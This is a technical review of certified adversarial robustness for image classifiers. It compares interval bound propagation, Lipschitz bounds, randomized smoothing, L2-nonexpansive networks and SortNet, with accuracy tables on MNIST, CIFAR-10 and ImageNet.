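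*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formula for linear networks, which have no activation functions. If every input has radius ε, the exact output radii are the row sums of |W_L⋯W₁| times ε, and the IBP radii are the row sums of |W_L|⋯|W₁| times ε. The exact radii can be smaller because multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values lets positive and negative terms cancel.

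Tightness is the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius. It is 1 if IBP is exact, and 1/2 in the example with sums and differences. A two-layer linear network has a tightness of 1 for every input box exactly when, for each input and output, the nonzero products of weights along the paths connecting them all have the same sign. The example violates this condition because the two paths from x₂ to the first output have products of 1 and −1.

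Networks without negative weights meet this condition, and few others do. When a network meets it and no weight or entry of W₂W₁ is zero, the signs in one row and one column of W₂W₁ determine all the others. With 1,024 inputs and outputs, that leaves 2,047 free signs out of more than a million. Flipping the signs of some inputs, hidden neurons and outputs then makes all the weights positive. In a ReLU network with the same sign pattern, each output can only rise, or only fall, as a given input rises. Such a network can't compute XOR from x and y alone, so requiring exact intervals severely limits the functions a network can compute.

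### Interval growth before training

The effects of random weights largely cancel, and IBP misses this. In a two-layer linear network with N hidden neurons and normally distributed weights, the exact radius grows like √N and the IBP radius like N. Mao and colleagues calculate the ratio of the two average radii exactly, and for large N it is close to

√(π/(2N))

This is 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons and 0.039 for 1,024. In ReLU networks, where about half of the hidden neurons are off, it is larger by a factor that approaches √2.

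Depth loosens the bounds more than width does. In a linear network with L layers, the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius is at most the two-layer value for the narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. With ten layers and a width of 500, this limit is 0.056⁵, so the IBP radius is on average at least 1.8 million times the exact one. In experiments by Mao and colleagues on untrained convolutional networks, both linear and ReLU, tightness also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

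Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated the growth of the intervals themselves. A row sum with n inputs is n times the average absolute weight. ReLU then halves the average width, because symmetric random weights make an interval from l to u as likely as one from −u to −l, and the widths that remain of these two after ReLU add up to u − l. The average width therefore grows in each layer by a factor of

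(n/2) · (average absolute weight)

For Xavier initialization, another common way to set starting weights, this factor is √n/4, or 45.25 in one fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs. For He initialization, it is √(n/π), or about 18 for 1,024 inputs, which is half the row sum of 36.

Over ten layers of width 1,024 with He initialization, the IBP bound on an ε-bounded perturbation grows by a factor of about 7 trillion. The product of the layers' L2 Lipschitz constants is about 33,000, and converting the ε-bound into an L2 bound at the input multiplies this by 32, to about a million. The L2 calculation therefore gives a far better L-infinity guarantee for this random network, although it is still very pessimistic.

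Shi and colleagues propose an initialization that sets the growth factor to exactly 1. It uses normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which for 1,024 inputs is 18 times smaller than in He initialization. This stabilizes training, which otherwise starts from very large bounds, but it does not make the bounds more accurate. Mao and colleagues point out that scaling the weights changes the exact radius and the IBP radius by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Without normalization, the signal would also shrink 18-fold per layer compared with He initialization. Shi and colleagues add batch normalization to every layer, which rescales both the signal and the intervals.

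### Interval growth after training

The exact radius is hard to compute in a ReLU network, so Mao and colleagues compare how fast the exact radius and the IBP radius start to grow as ε rises from zero. Near a given input, each ReLU stays either on or off, so the formula for linear networks applies. They checked this local measure of tightness against exact calculations on a small convolutional network for MNIST. The average relative error was at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05, the value used in training, and 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

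They then measured local tightness in a four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 in five ways. PGD training uses adversarial examples found by an attack, without interval bounds. COLT uses certified bounds other than interval bounds, and IBP-R adds interval bounds as a weak penalty. SABR propagates small boxes inside the permitted region, while IBP training propagates the whole region.

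| Training method | Tightness, ε = 2/255 | Tightness, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| COLT | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 |

After PGD training with ε = 2/255, the intervals grow about 1,000 times as fast as the true ranges. After IBP training with ε = 8/255, they are only 2.4% too wide. Training against the intervals thus removes nearly all of the excess width caused by lost cancellation, but it lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. IBP's intervals are too loose to measure how robust the PGD-trained network is, so their looseness is not evidence that the network is fragile.

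Mao and colleagues also prove that, for linear networks, a small training step does not lower tightness if it reduces the extra loss caused by the intervals. The proof assumes that tightness is the same for every input-output pair and that the exact radii respond much less to weight changes than the IBP radii do. A ratio of 1/(1 + 4M) between these responses is small enough, where M is the network's L-infinity constant, but for M = 10 this is only 1/41. Nothing ensures such a small ratio in practice, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the proof.

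Training can narrow the intervals by switching neurons off, since a neuron whose upper bound is below zero passes on no uncertainty. Shi and colleagues observed that IBP training tends to produce such neurons, and that too many of them limit what the network can learn. They report that batch normalization in every layer reduces the imbalance between inactive and active neurons.

Some growth is real rather than an artefact of the intervals. Suppose that one linear layer compresses d inputs to k values, and a second reconstructs the inputs from them. If the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction can be perfect, and the whole map is nonexpansive in the L2 norm. But for a random subspace with k = 100 and very large d, the exact L-infinity radius still grows about 8-fold on average, according to a formula that Mao and colleagues derive. IBP gives about 64-fold growth. One factor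 of 8 is real and comes from squeezing a box through a narrow layer, and the other comes from lost cancellation.

### Tighter Lipschitz estimates

IBP covers a region around one image, while a Lipschitz constant covers all inputs and needs computing only once. The usual estimate is the product of the layers' constants, which also ignores how layers interact. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, improve it by splitting ReLU into two halves:

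ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

The first half is linear, so the weight matrices before and after it merge into one. For the L2 constant of a network with three layers, this gives the estimate

¼ · (‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖·‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖)

where ‖W‖ is the L2 constant of a matrix. No term exceeds the last one, which is the usual product, so the average can't exceed it either. It can't be less than a quarter of the product. With m layers there are 2^(m−1) terms, but a recursive formula needs only the norms of all blocks of consecutive layers, which is 55 norms for ten layers.

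A second, tighter estimate treats each ReLU as either on or off and takes the largest L2 constant over all on/off combinations. Combettes and Pesquet compared the estimates on 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs.

| Estimate | Norms to compute | Average ratio to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 3 | 1 |
| Average of four terms | 6 | 0.67 |
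| Maximum over all switch settings | 65,536 | 0.45 |
| Same weights without ReLU, a lower limit for the other estimates | 1 | 0.37 |

The estimates improve on the product by factors of 1.5 and 2.2, which are small gains in very small networks. The better estimate quickly becomes infeasible to compute as networks grow, since 100 hidden neurons have more than 10³⁰ switch settings. The average of the terms gives no improvement for activation functions such as the absolute value or sorting, because these have no linear half to separate out.

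The maximum over switch settings also works for the L-infinity norm. Combettes and Pesquet prove that it never exceeds the corresponding norm of the product |W_m|⋯|W₁|, the matrix that determines the IBP radii when all neurons are on. For the L-infinity norm, four quantities therefore stand in a fixed order, from smallest to largest:

- the network's true constant;
- the maximum over switch settings;
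- the largest row sum of |W_m|⋯|W₁|;
- the product of the layers' largest row sums.

The last two bounds can differ considerably. Suppose that a first layer has two neurons with row sums of 1 and 100, and that an output neuron gives them weights of 100 and 1. The product of the largest row sums is 100 × 101 = 10,100. Multiplying the absolute matrices first gives 100 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 200, with almost no extra computation. The bounds fall in the same order for the L1 norm, with column sums instead of row sums. In the network of sums and differences, the column sums also give 4 instead of the exact 2, so bounding whole layers in the L1 norm can also miss cancellations.

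Semidefinite relaxation offers a compromise between cost and accuracy. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the maximum over switch settings in the L-infinity norm is the largest value of

Σₖ Σⱼ vₖ · λₖ · wₖⱼ · sⱼ

Here wₖⱼ is the weight from input j to hidden neuron k, and vₖ is that neuron's weight in the output. The switch λₖ is 0 or 1, and sⱼ is 1 or −1 depending on whether the attacker raises or lowers input j. Writing λₖ as (1 + tₖ)/2 replaces each switch with a sign tₖ, which is also 1 or −1. The relaxation replaces every sign with a vector of length 1 and every product of two signs with the dot product of their vectors, which turns the search into a convex problem. By Grothendieck's inequality, the result is less than 1.79 times the true maximum for a network of any size. IBP can be off by a factor of about 18 in a random ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons.

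However, the semidefinite relaxation takes a lot of computation. For a network with 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden neurons, the unknown is a matrix with 1,809 rows and 1.6 million distinct entries. Shi and colleagues mention an early use of semidefinite relaxations for certified training, which was limited to small two-layer models. In deeper networks, each term multiplies more than two unknowns, so the factor of 1.79 does not directly apply.

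Linear relaxations bound each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of by two numbers, so they preserve cancellations. In the example with sums and differences, they give the exact 2ε. They lose accuracy only at neurons whose sign is uncertain. If the input of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the best straight line above the ReLU is up to 1/2 too high. According to Mao and colleagues, only about 1% of neurons are uncertain in the networks and at the perturbation sizes usually studied. But computing linear bounds for all neurons of a layer requires multiplying whole matrices together. At a width of 1,024, one such product takes about a billion multiplications, compared with about two million for IBP.

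### When the computed constant is wrong

A Lipschitz estimate is only useful for certification if it is a true upper bound, because an estimate that is too small makes the certified radius too large. A program can compute the L1 and L-infinity norms of a matrix directly from sums of absolute weights. The L2 norm has no such formula, so many programs approximate it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose to find the direction that the matrix stretches most. Every intermediate value is a lower bound on the norm. For example, if a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 2, its norm is 2, but an iteration that starts at (1, 0) always returns 1.

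Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* how badly this kind of calculation can fail in practice. They took an ordinary MNIST network and an existing certifier for the L2 norm, then repeatedly halved the weights in the network's second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which hardly changes its Lipschitz constant. A programming error then made the certifier compute a constant that was far too small. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images had a correct prediction that was robust to perturbations of L2 size 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples of this size for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

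The same certifier also accepted any output whose scores were all equal, and rounding errors could reduce its constants to zero when weights were tiny. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier for fully connected ReLU networks that calculates with exact fractions, and a machine-checked proof that it is correct. It multiplies upper bounds on the layers' L2 constants. For the last layer, it uses the length of the difference between two rows of the weight matrix, which directly bounds the difference between two scores. The proof makes the constant reliable but no tighter, because it is still a product over layers.

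### Converting a radius to another norm

A radius in one norm also guarantees a radius in the others, because of the inequalities between norms. For example, if a prediction is stable for all perturbations with an L2 norm below r, it is also stable whenever each of the d input coordinates changes by less than r/√d.

| Certified radius r in | Guaranteed in L1 | Guaranteed in L2 | Guaranteed in L-infinity |
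|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | r | r/√d | r/d |
| L2 | r | r | r/√d |
| L-infinity | r | r | r |

On CIFAR-10, a certificate for the common L2 radius of 36/255 does not imply one for the common L-infinity radius of 8/255, or vice versa. The input dimension d is 3,072, so the factor √d is 55.4 and the L2 certificate guarantees an L-infinity radius of only about 0.65/255. The L-infinity certificate guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255.

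The converted radius is a worst-case guarantee, so a particular network may withstand larger perturbations. If its scores depend on a single pixel, the distance to the decision boundary is the same in all three norms. The conversion doesn't account for this because a radius doesn't specify the boundary's direction.

### Larger distances allow larger margins

L1 and L2 constraints give looser bounds against ε-bounded perturbations, by factors of d and √d, but they also allow the scores to differ more. Two vectors of zeros and ones that differ in k places are at distance 1 in the L-infinity norm, √k in the L2 norm and k in the L1 norm. A nonexpansive score can differ by as much as this distance between the two vectors. If they differ in 192 places, an L1-nonexpansive score can differ by 192, and an L-infinity-nonexpansive score by only 1.

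If the two vectors have different labels, they can't both have a radius larger than half the distance between them. Converting this limit to the L-infinity norm gives the largest radius that each kind of certificate could achieve for both vectors. The numbers here are for d = 3,072 and k = 192, so the vectors differ in one sixteenth of their coordinates.

| Norm | Distance | Largest radius for both vectors | Guaranteed in L-infinity |
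|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 192 | 96 | 1/32 |
| L2 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 1/8 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When the vectors differ in k of d places, the last column contains k/(2d), ½·√(k/d) and 1/2. The L1 value equals the radius that averaging achieves when an image differs from an all-white one by k black pixels. The L1 certificate is worse than the L-infinity certificate by a factor of d if the vectors differ in a single place, and all three values are equal if they differ everywhere.

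For images with intermediate grey values, the L1 distance divided by d is the average absolute difference between the pixels, the L2 distance divided by √d is the root-mean-square difference, and the L-infinity distance is the largest difference. The L1 radius that can be certified, divided by d, is at most half the average difference. For two images that differ by 0.2 on average and by 0.9 at most, the limits are 0.1 for L1 and 0.45 for L-infinity. The L1 limit is 4.5 times smaller rather than 3,072 times smaller, and it still exceeds 8/255. These limits depend only on the data, and the radii certified for a real network may be far smaller.

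### The dimension barrier for randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant for the network. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent prediction. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the same answer with probability p above 1/2, the certified L2 radius is

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

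where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The method needs many runs, and Zhang and colleagues mention 100,000 for a single image as an example. The certificate also holds only with high probability. Even if all 100,000 answers agree, one can only be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, so the radius is at most about 3.8σ.

Converting the L2 radius to the L-infinity norm again divides it by √d. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore requires an L2 radius of 1.74, so σ must be at least 0.46 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the same L-infinity radius would require a σ of 3.2, more than three times the brightness range.

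Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite several theoretical results showing that smoothing can't give useful L-infinity guarantees for radii above the order of 1/√d. To see why, suppose that the noise is independent in each of the d pixels, with standard deviation σ, and that the network classifies by the sum of the pixels. Raising every pixel by ε shifts the sum by dε, while the noise gives the sum a standard deviation of only √d·σ. Unless σ is at least of the order of √d·ε, the perturbation can reverse almost all of the noisy predictions. A certificate based only on how often each answer occurs must hold even for such a network.

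This argument assumes that the certificate doesn't use the network's weights. The barrier on the radius also assumes that σ can't grow with d, because too much noise would hide the image. But σ can double if an image is enlarged by repeating each pixel four times, because averaging the copies halves the noise. Since √d also doubles, the L-infinity radius stays the same. The barrier is therefore most severe when additional pixels carry new information.

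### What IBP cannot certify

Some limits of IBP remain whichever network we choose. Consider the function min(x, 2 − x), which rises until x = 1 and then falls. When x lies between 1 − t and 1 + t, with t between 0 and 1, the output lies between 1 − t and 1, a range of width t. Suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer computes this function exactly. As x increases, each hidden neuron's contribution to the output only rises or only falls, and the width of the IBP interval is the sum of the sizes of these changes. The output rises by t and then falls by t, so the sizes must add up to at least 2t. The interval is therefore at least twice as wide as the true range, however small t is and however many neurons the network has.

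Each additional change of direction in the function makes the IBP bound looser. If the output moves between 0 and 1 ten times within the permitted region, the true range has width 1, but the IBP interval has width at least 10. The argument applies to networks with a single input and a single hidden layer that represent the function exactly.

Mao and colleagues cite two more general results. Baader and others (2020) proved that ReLU networks with IBP certificates can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Mirman and others (2022) proved that IBP can't be precise for functions with points of non-invertibility, such as the peak of min(x, 2 − x). The two results are compatible because a small absolute error can still be as large as the true range near a peak. According to Zhang and colleagues, the practical consequence of the second result is that on some simple datasets,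 IBP can't certify sufficient robustness for any standard ReLU network.

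## Experiments that train networks to be nonexpansive

Bounds computed for a finished network are often too large to be useful, so many researchers constrain the network during training to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a chosen norm. Each prediction's margin then gives a certified radius directly. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary residual network, has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A network with an L2 Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only about 0.34 but a certified radius of 0.24.

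The constraint makes the certificates valid, but training also has to push the class scores apart to make them large. It can no longer do this by scaling the scores up.

### L2-nonexpansive networks

Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, make every hidden layer nonexpansive from L2 to L2. The L2 constant of a weight matrix W is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. This eigenvalue is expensive to compute at every training step, but it never exceeds the largest absolute row sum of WᵀW, or that of WWᵀ. In one version of the method, the layer therefore uses the weights

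W/√b

where b is the smaller of these two row sums. For the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]], both are 3, so the layer divides its weights by 1.73. The exact L2 constant is 1.62, which leaves the layer with a constant of 0.93 instead of 1. Ten such layers have a combined constant of at most 0.51, so the bound is safe but can waste part of the permitted slope.

A convolution applies the same small filter at many positions, so each pixel enters several weighted sums, up to 25 for a 5 × 5 filter that moves one pixel at a time. Copying a vector 25 times multiplies its L2 norm by 5, so the layer also divides its input by 5.

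Qian and Wegman then try to preserve as much distance as possible between images with different labels, because a network that maps two such images close together cannot give both a large margin. ReLU loses distance by turning both −1 and −3 into 0. They replace it with a pair of outputs, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which keeps the two values apart. Many image networks also contain pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with its maximum. If a window contains four ones in one image and four zeros in another, the L2 distance between the windows is 2, but the maxima differ by only 1. Taking the L2 norm of each window instead preserves the full distance in this example.

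The constraint on the last layer is looser, requiring only that each class score be L2-nonexpansive on its own. With ten classes, the vector of scores can then have an L2 constant of up to √10, but this excess cannot accumulate because no layer follows. Two scores can each move towards the other by ‖Δx‖₂, so the certified radius is m/2 instead of m/√2. Qian and Wegman accept the smaller factor because large margins are easier to reach this way.

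Their loss, the quantity that training minimises, has three terms. Two are versions of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which turns scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. These terms first multiply the scores by adjustable factors, because a nonexpansive network's scores are too close together for cross-entropy. For example, if the top class leads nine equal rivals by 0.1, its probability is only 0.11. Multiplying the scores by 50 raises it to 0.94. The factors are used only in training, so they don't affect the certificate. The third term rewards the margin directly. For confident correct predictions, it is close to minus the average margin.

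The results are accuracies under attack, not certified accuracies. Qian and Wegman compared their networks with publicly available ones that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. The table gives the lowest accuracy over all the attack lengths they tried, up to a million iterations on MNIST and 100,000 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, L2 size 3 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, L2 size 1.5 |
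|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.5% | 7.6% | 87.1% | 8.7% |
| L2-nonexpansive | 98.7% | 20.1% | 79.2% | 10.1% |
| L2-nonexpansive, adversarially trained | 98.2% | 24.4% | 77.2% | 20.4% |

The comparison somewhat favours the nonexpansive networks, because the public networks were trained against L-infinity perturbations. Qian and Wegman chose those networks because the only published networks trained against L2 perturbations did worse.

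On MNIST, the accuracy of the adversarially trained network kept falling with longer attacks, from 51.5% after 1,000 iterations to 7.6% after a million. The L2-nonexpansive network stayed at 20.1% from 10,000 iterations onwards. Qian and Wegman attribute this stability to the guarantee, but the guarantee cannot explain all of it, because the network's average margin of 2.8 certifies a radius of only 1.4, less than half the tested perturbation size of 3. For a typical image, surviving the attack at that size therefore shows only that this attack found no adversarial example.

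Removing the weight constraint raised the average margin on MNIST to 68.3, but accuracy was 0% after 1,000 attack iterations. With the constraint but without the margin term, accuracy under this attack was 8.9%, compared with 20.3% for the full method. Substituting ordinary max-pooling gave 9.9% accuracy, and substituting ordinary ReLU gave 15.1%. Layers that satisfy the same constraint can therefore preserve considerably different amounts of useful signal.

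### L2 training in 2026

In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues distinguish three main ways researchers now enforce the L2 constraint. The oldest adds a penalty that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal matrix, because orthogonal matrices preserve all L2 distances. Training balances this penalty against the classification error, so the weights end up only nearly orthogonal and a Lipschitz constant of 1 is not guaranteed.

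Most current methods instead compute valid weights from unrestricted parameters. For example, with two neurons, any number t gives an orthogonal matrix with rows (cos t, −sin t) and (sin t, cos t), so training can adjust t freely. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) refine the row-sum bound that Qian and Wegman used. They divide each column of W by the square root of the corresponding absolute row sum of WᵀW, instead of dividing the whole matrix by one number. For [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the divisors are √2 and √3, and the resulting matrix has an L2 constant of exactly 1, compared with 0.93 when the whole matrix is divided by √3.

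The third approach starts with orthogonal matrices and uses a training step that keeps them orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson took this approach in LipNeXt, which they presented in 2026 as a way to scale certified networks to billions of parameters. No such training step is known for convolution filters, so LipNeXt imitates a convolution. It mixes the values at each position with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them to neighbouring positions and applies the transposed matrix. Each of these operations preserves the L2 norm. LipNeXt also uses reduced numerical precision to save computation, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

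Newer losses enlarge the margin more selectively. If a network's L2 Lipschitz constant is 1, certifying a radius ε requires a margin above √2·ε. GloRo adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·ε. If this class scores highest, the prediction isn't certified at ε, so ordinary cross-entropy over all the scores, including this one, trains for accuracy and certification together. BRONet, from 2025, reduces the reward for margins that already exceed the target, so training can concentrate on images not yet certified.

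More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues report that artificially generated images have added up to 8% to certified accuracy in some experiments. They also cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

According to the tutorial by Brau and colleagues, the best method depends on the memory and computation available, the architecture and the radius to certify. The radius of 0.24 in their CIFAR-10 example is only 1.1/255 when converted to the L-infinity norm.

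Transformers still have smaller certified radii than convolutional networks, and LipNeXt uses shifts and orthogonal matrices instead of attention to reach its scale. For text, Brau and colleagues describe a different kind of certificate, which guarantees that a prediction stays the same after a certain number of edits to the input (Abad Rocamora and others, 2025). Edit distance suits text better than any of the three norms because words have no continuous values that an attacker could change by ε.

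### Making L-infinity-distance networks trainable

L-infinity-distance neurons satisfy their constraint automatically but are hard to train. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues started with the Lp distance and gradually raised p, and they also had to solve three other problems.

Each neuron outputs a distance, which is never negative, so the outputs drift upwards from layer to layer. With standard normal parameters and an input of zeros, a neuron with d inputs outputs about √(2 ln d), or about 4 for a CIFAR-10 image, and each later layer adds to this. Batch normalization would stop the drift, but it also divides by the standard deviation, which would change the Lipschitz constant. Zhang and colleagues therefore only subtract the mean. After training, the mean is fixed, so it cancels in the difference between two outputs and leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged.

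Deeper networks also fitted the training data worse than shallow ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore initialized the extra layers to pass their input on almost unchanged. Where a layer had the same width as the one before it, they set the jth parameter of neuron j to −10. The neuron's largest distance is then usually |xⱼ + 10|, which equals xⱼ + 10 for ordinary values of xⱼ, and subtracting the mean removes the 10.

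The remaining problem was weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all parameters slightly at each training step. It usually uses the L2 norm of the parameters, which doesn't determine the size of an L-infinity distance. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a version that uses the neuron's current Lp norm. As p grows, this version acts mainly on the largest parameter.

Their comparison on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, shows how much depends on these choices. Every row uses the same six-layer network.

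| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity distance from the start | 28.21% | 7.02% |
| Gradually increasing p | 55.63% | 32.56% |
| The same, starting close to the identity | 56.15% | 32.71% |
| The same, with ordinary weight decay | 53.64% | 29.01% |
| The same, with Lp weight decay | 56.80% | 33.30% |

In theory, the first network can approximate nonexpansive functions as well as the last, yet it certifies about a fifth as many images. A poor result from a constrained network is therefore weak evidence that the network cannot represent a better function.

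Zhang and colleagues also put two standard layers on top of an L-infinity-distance network. The lower part changes each of its outputs by at most ε, so IBP can start there with a radius of ε and loses cancellations only in the top two layers. On CIFAR-10, this hybrid certified 35.42% of the images, but its clean accuracy was 50.80%, six percentage points below the pure network's. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, it reached 87.91% clean accuracy and 79.23% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1. CROWN-IBP, which trains standard networks using both intervals and linear relaxation, reached 84.31% and 78.01%.

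### A better loss, and SortNet

The 2021 networks learned with a hinge loss, which penalises an image until its margin reaches a chosen threshold. A follow-up paper in 2022 kept the L-infinity-distance neurons but changed the training, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%. SortNet uses a similar loss. In the SortNet paper, Zhang and colleagues write it as

λ · (cross-entropy of the scaled scores) + (hinge loss, only for correctly classified images)

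The scale is learned, as in the L2 networks. The network first learns to classify through the cross-entropy loss. λ then falls to a hundredth of its starting value, so training gradually shifts toward enlarging the margins of correct predictions. A misclassified image has a certified radius of zero whatever its margin, so it contributes nothing to the hinge term.

SortNet keeps the gradual increase in p and the subtraction of the mean. On CIFAR-10, it trains for 3,000 epochs (passes through the data). Each epoch takes about 14 seconds on one graphics card, so training takes almost 12 hours. Like the distance networks, the SortNets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are fully connected, with 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer. Some versions again have two standard layers on top.

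### Comparison with IBP training

The SortNet paper gives the following accuracies for MNIST. "IBP with short warmup" is the method of Shi and colleagues. COLT certifies its networks with an exact but slow solver.

| Method | Clean, 0.1 | Certified, 0.1 | Clean, 0.3 | Certified, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 97.0% | 79.0% | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| IBP | 98.92% | 97.25% | 97.88% | 91.79% |
| IBP with short warmup | 98.84% | 97.95% | 97.67% | 93.10% |
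| CROWN-IBP | 98.83% | 97.76% | 98.18% | 92.98% |
| COLT | 99.2% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 85.7% |
| L-infinity-distance, 2021 | 98.66% | 97.73% | 98.54% | 92.64% |
| L-infinity-distance, 2022 | 98.93% | 97.95% | 98.56% | 93.20% |
| SortNet | 99.01% | 98.14% | 98.46% | 93.40% |

Zhang and colleagues give no separate figures for ordinary networks with bounded row sums. They cite *Lipschitz-Margin Training* for the finding that these networks reach only extremely small L-infinity radii, even on MNIST.

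Apart from MaxMin, and COLT at 0.3, all the methods are close together. SortNet's lead over IBP with short warmup at 0.3 is 0.30 percentage points, or 30 of the 10,000 test images. The differences are larger on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 61.46% | 44.79% | 50.99% | 29.19% |
| IBP with short warmup | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
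| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 53.97% | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| L-infinity-distance, 2021 | 60.33% | 50.94% | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| L-infinity-distance, 2022 | 60.61% | 54.12% | 54.30% | 40.06% |
| SortNet | 65.96% | 56.67% | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| SortNet with standard layers on top | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.13% | 39.99% |

At 8/255, the constrained networks did clearly better. SortNet's certified accuracy was 5.4 percentage points higher than that of the best IBP-based method in the table, and its clean accuracy was also higher. At 2/255, COLT beat SortNet by 3.6 points in certified accuracy and by more than 10 in clean accuracy. However, COLT took about 100,000 seconds (28 hours) to certify the test set, compared with 8 seconds for SortNet.

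Randomized smoothing shows the same dependence on the radius. The best certified accuracies that Zhang and colleagues list for it are 62.6% at 2/255, which is higher than every method in the table, and 25.2% at 8/255, which is lower than all of them. The larger radius needs much more noise.

On larger datasets, certified accuracy was low for every method. On ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and 1,000 classes, the best SortNet reached 14.79% clean accuracy and 9.54% certified accuracy at 1/255. CROWN-IBP reached 16.23% and 8.73%. A smaller SortNet reached 9.02% certified accuracy and took 715 seconds per epoch to train, compared with 16,269 for CROWN-IBP. Both SortNets had standard layers on top.

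The 2022 training method for distance networks did poorly on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Zhang and colleagues tried several settings but certified only 11.04% of its images at 1/255, compared with 16.31% for the 2021 hybrid. They suspect the method does not suit problems with many classes. SortNet certified 18.18%, and IBP with short warmup certified 17.64%.

All these L-infinity results date from 2022 or earlier, so they cannot show which approach leads in 2026.

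### How large the differences really are

SortNet's headline figures are the best of eight training runs. The median run is a fairer estimate of what the method achieves.

| Dataset and perturbation | SortNet, best run | SortNet, median run | Best IBP-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.14% | 98.07% | 97.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% | 93.38% | 93.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% | 56.47% | 53.97% |
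| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 40.08% | 34.97% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.18% | 17.64% | 17.64% |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | 9.54% | 9.41% | 8.73% |

The lead disappears on TinyImageNet but remains large on CIFAR-10 at both radii. At 8/255, however, the median SortNet is only 0.02 percentage points ahead of the 2022 distance network, whereas better training had improved the distance network by 6.76 points without changing its neurons. At this radius, the training method mattered far more than replacing one order statistic with a weighted sum of all of them.

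SortNet's advantage over the 2022 distance network is more convincing at 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, its median certified accuracy is 56.22% without standard layers on top, compared with 54.12% for the distance network. Longer training does not explain the difference. When Zhang and colleagues cut SortNet's training to 1,800 epochs, which took less total time than training the distance network, its certified accuracy was still 56.05%. At 8/255, the shorter training gave 39.81%, slightly below the distance network.

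Zhang and colleagues trained SortNets with different values of ρ, which controls how much weight goes to entries below the largest. With everything else unchanged, certified accuracy was often over five percentage points higher with ρ = 0.3 than with ρ = 0, which restricts the neurons to the maximum. They conclude that the additional order statistics help. But ρ also sets the probability that the random mask removes a value during training, so with ρ = 0 there is no mask. They note that such masks can prevent overfitting. To separate the two effects, one could train a distance network with random masks but keep only the maximum in the finished network.

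### Do the results support the expressiveness theorems?

On MNIST, the order of the methods fits the theorems. Networks that combine inputs only through weighted sums do worst, shallow MaxMin networks do better, and networks whose neurons can take a maximum over all their inputs do best. The perturbation of 0.3 is also a demanding test of expressiveness. Two images with different labels cannot both have a radius above 1/2, so 0.3 is 60% of the possible maximum. A network can reach it only if its scores change at close to the steepest permitted rate. The MaxMin network's certified accuracy falls from 79.0% at a perturbation of 0.1 to 2.0% at 0.3.

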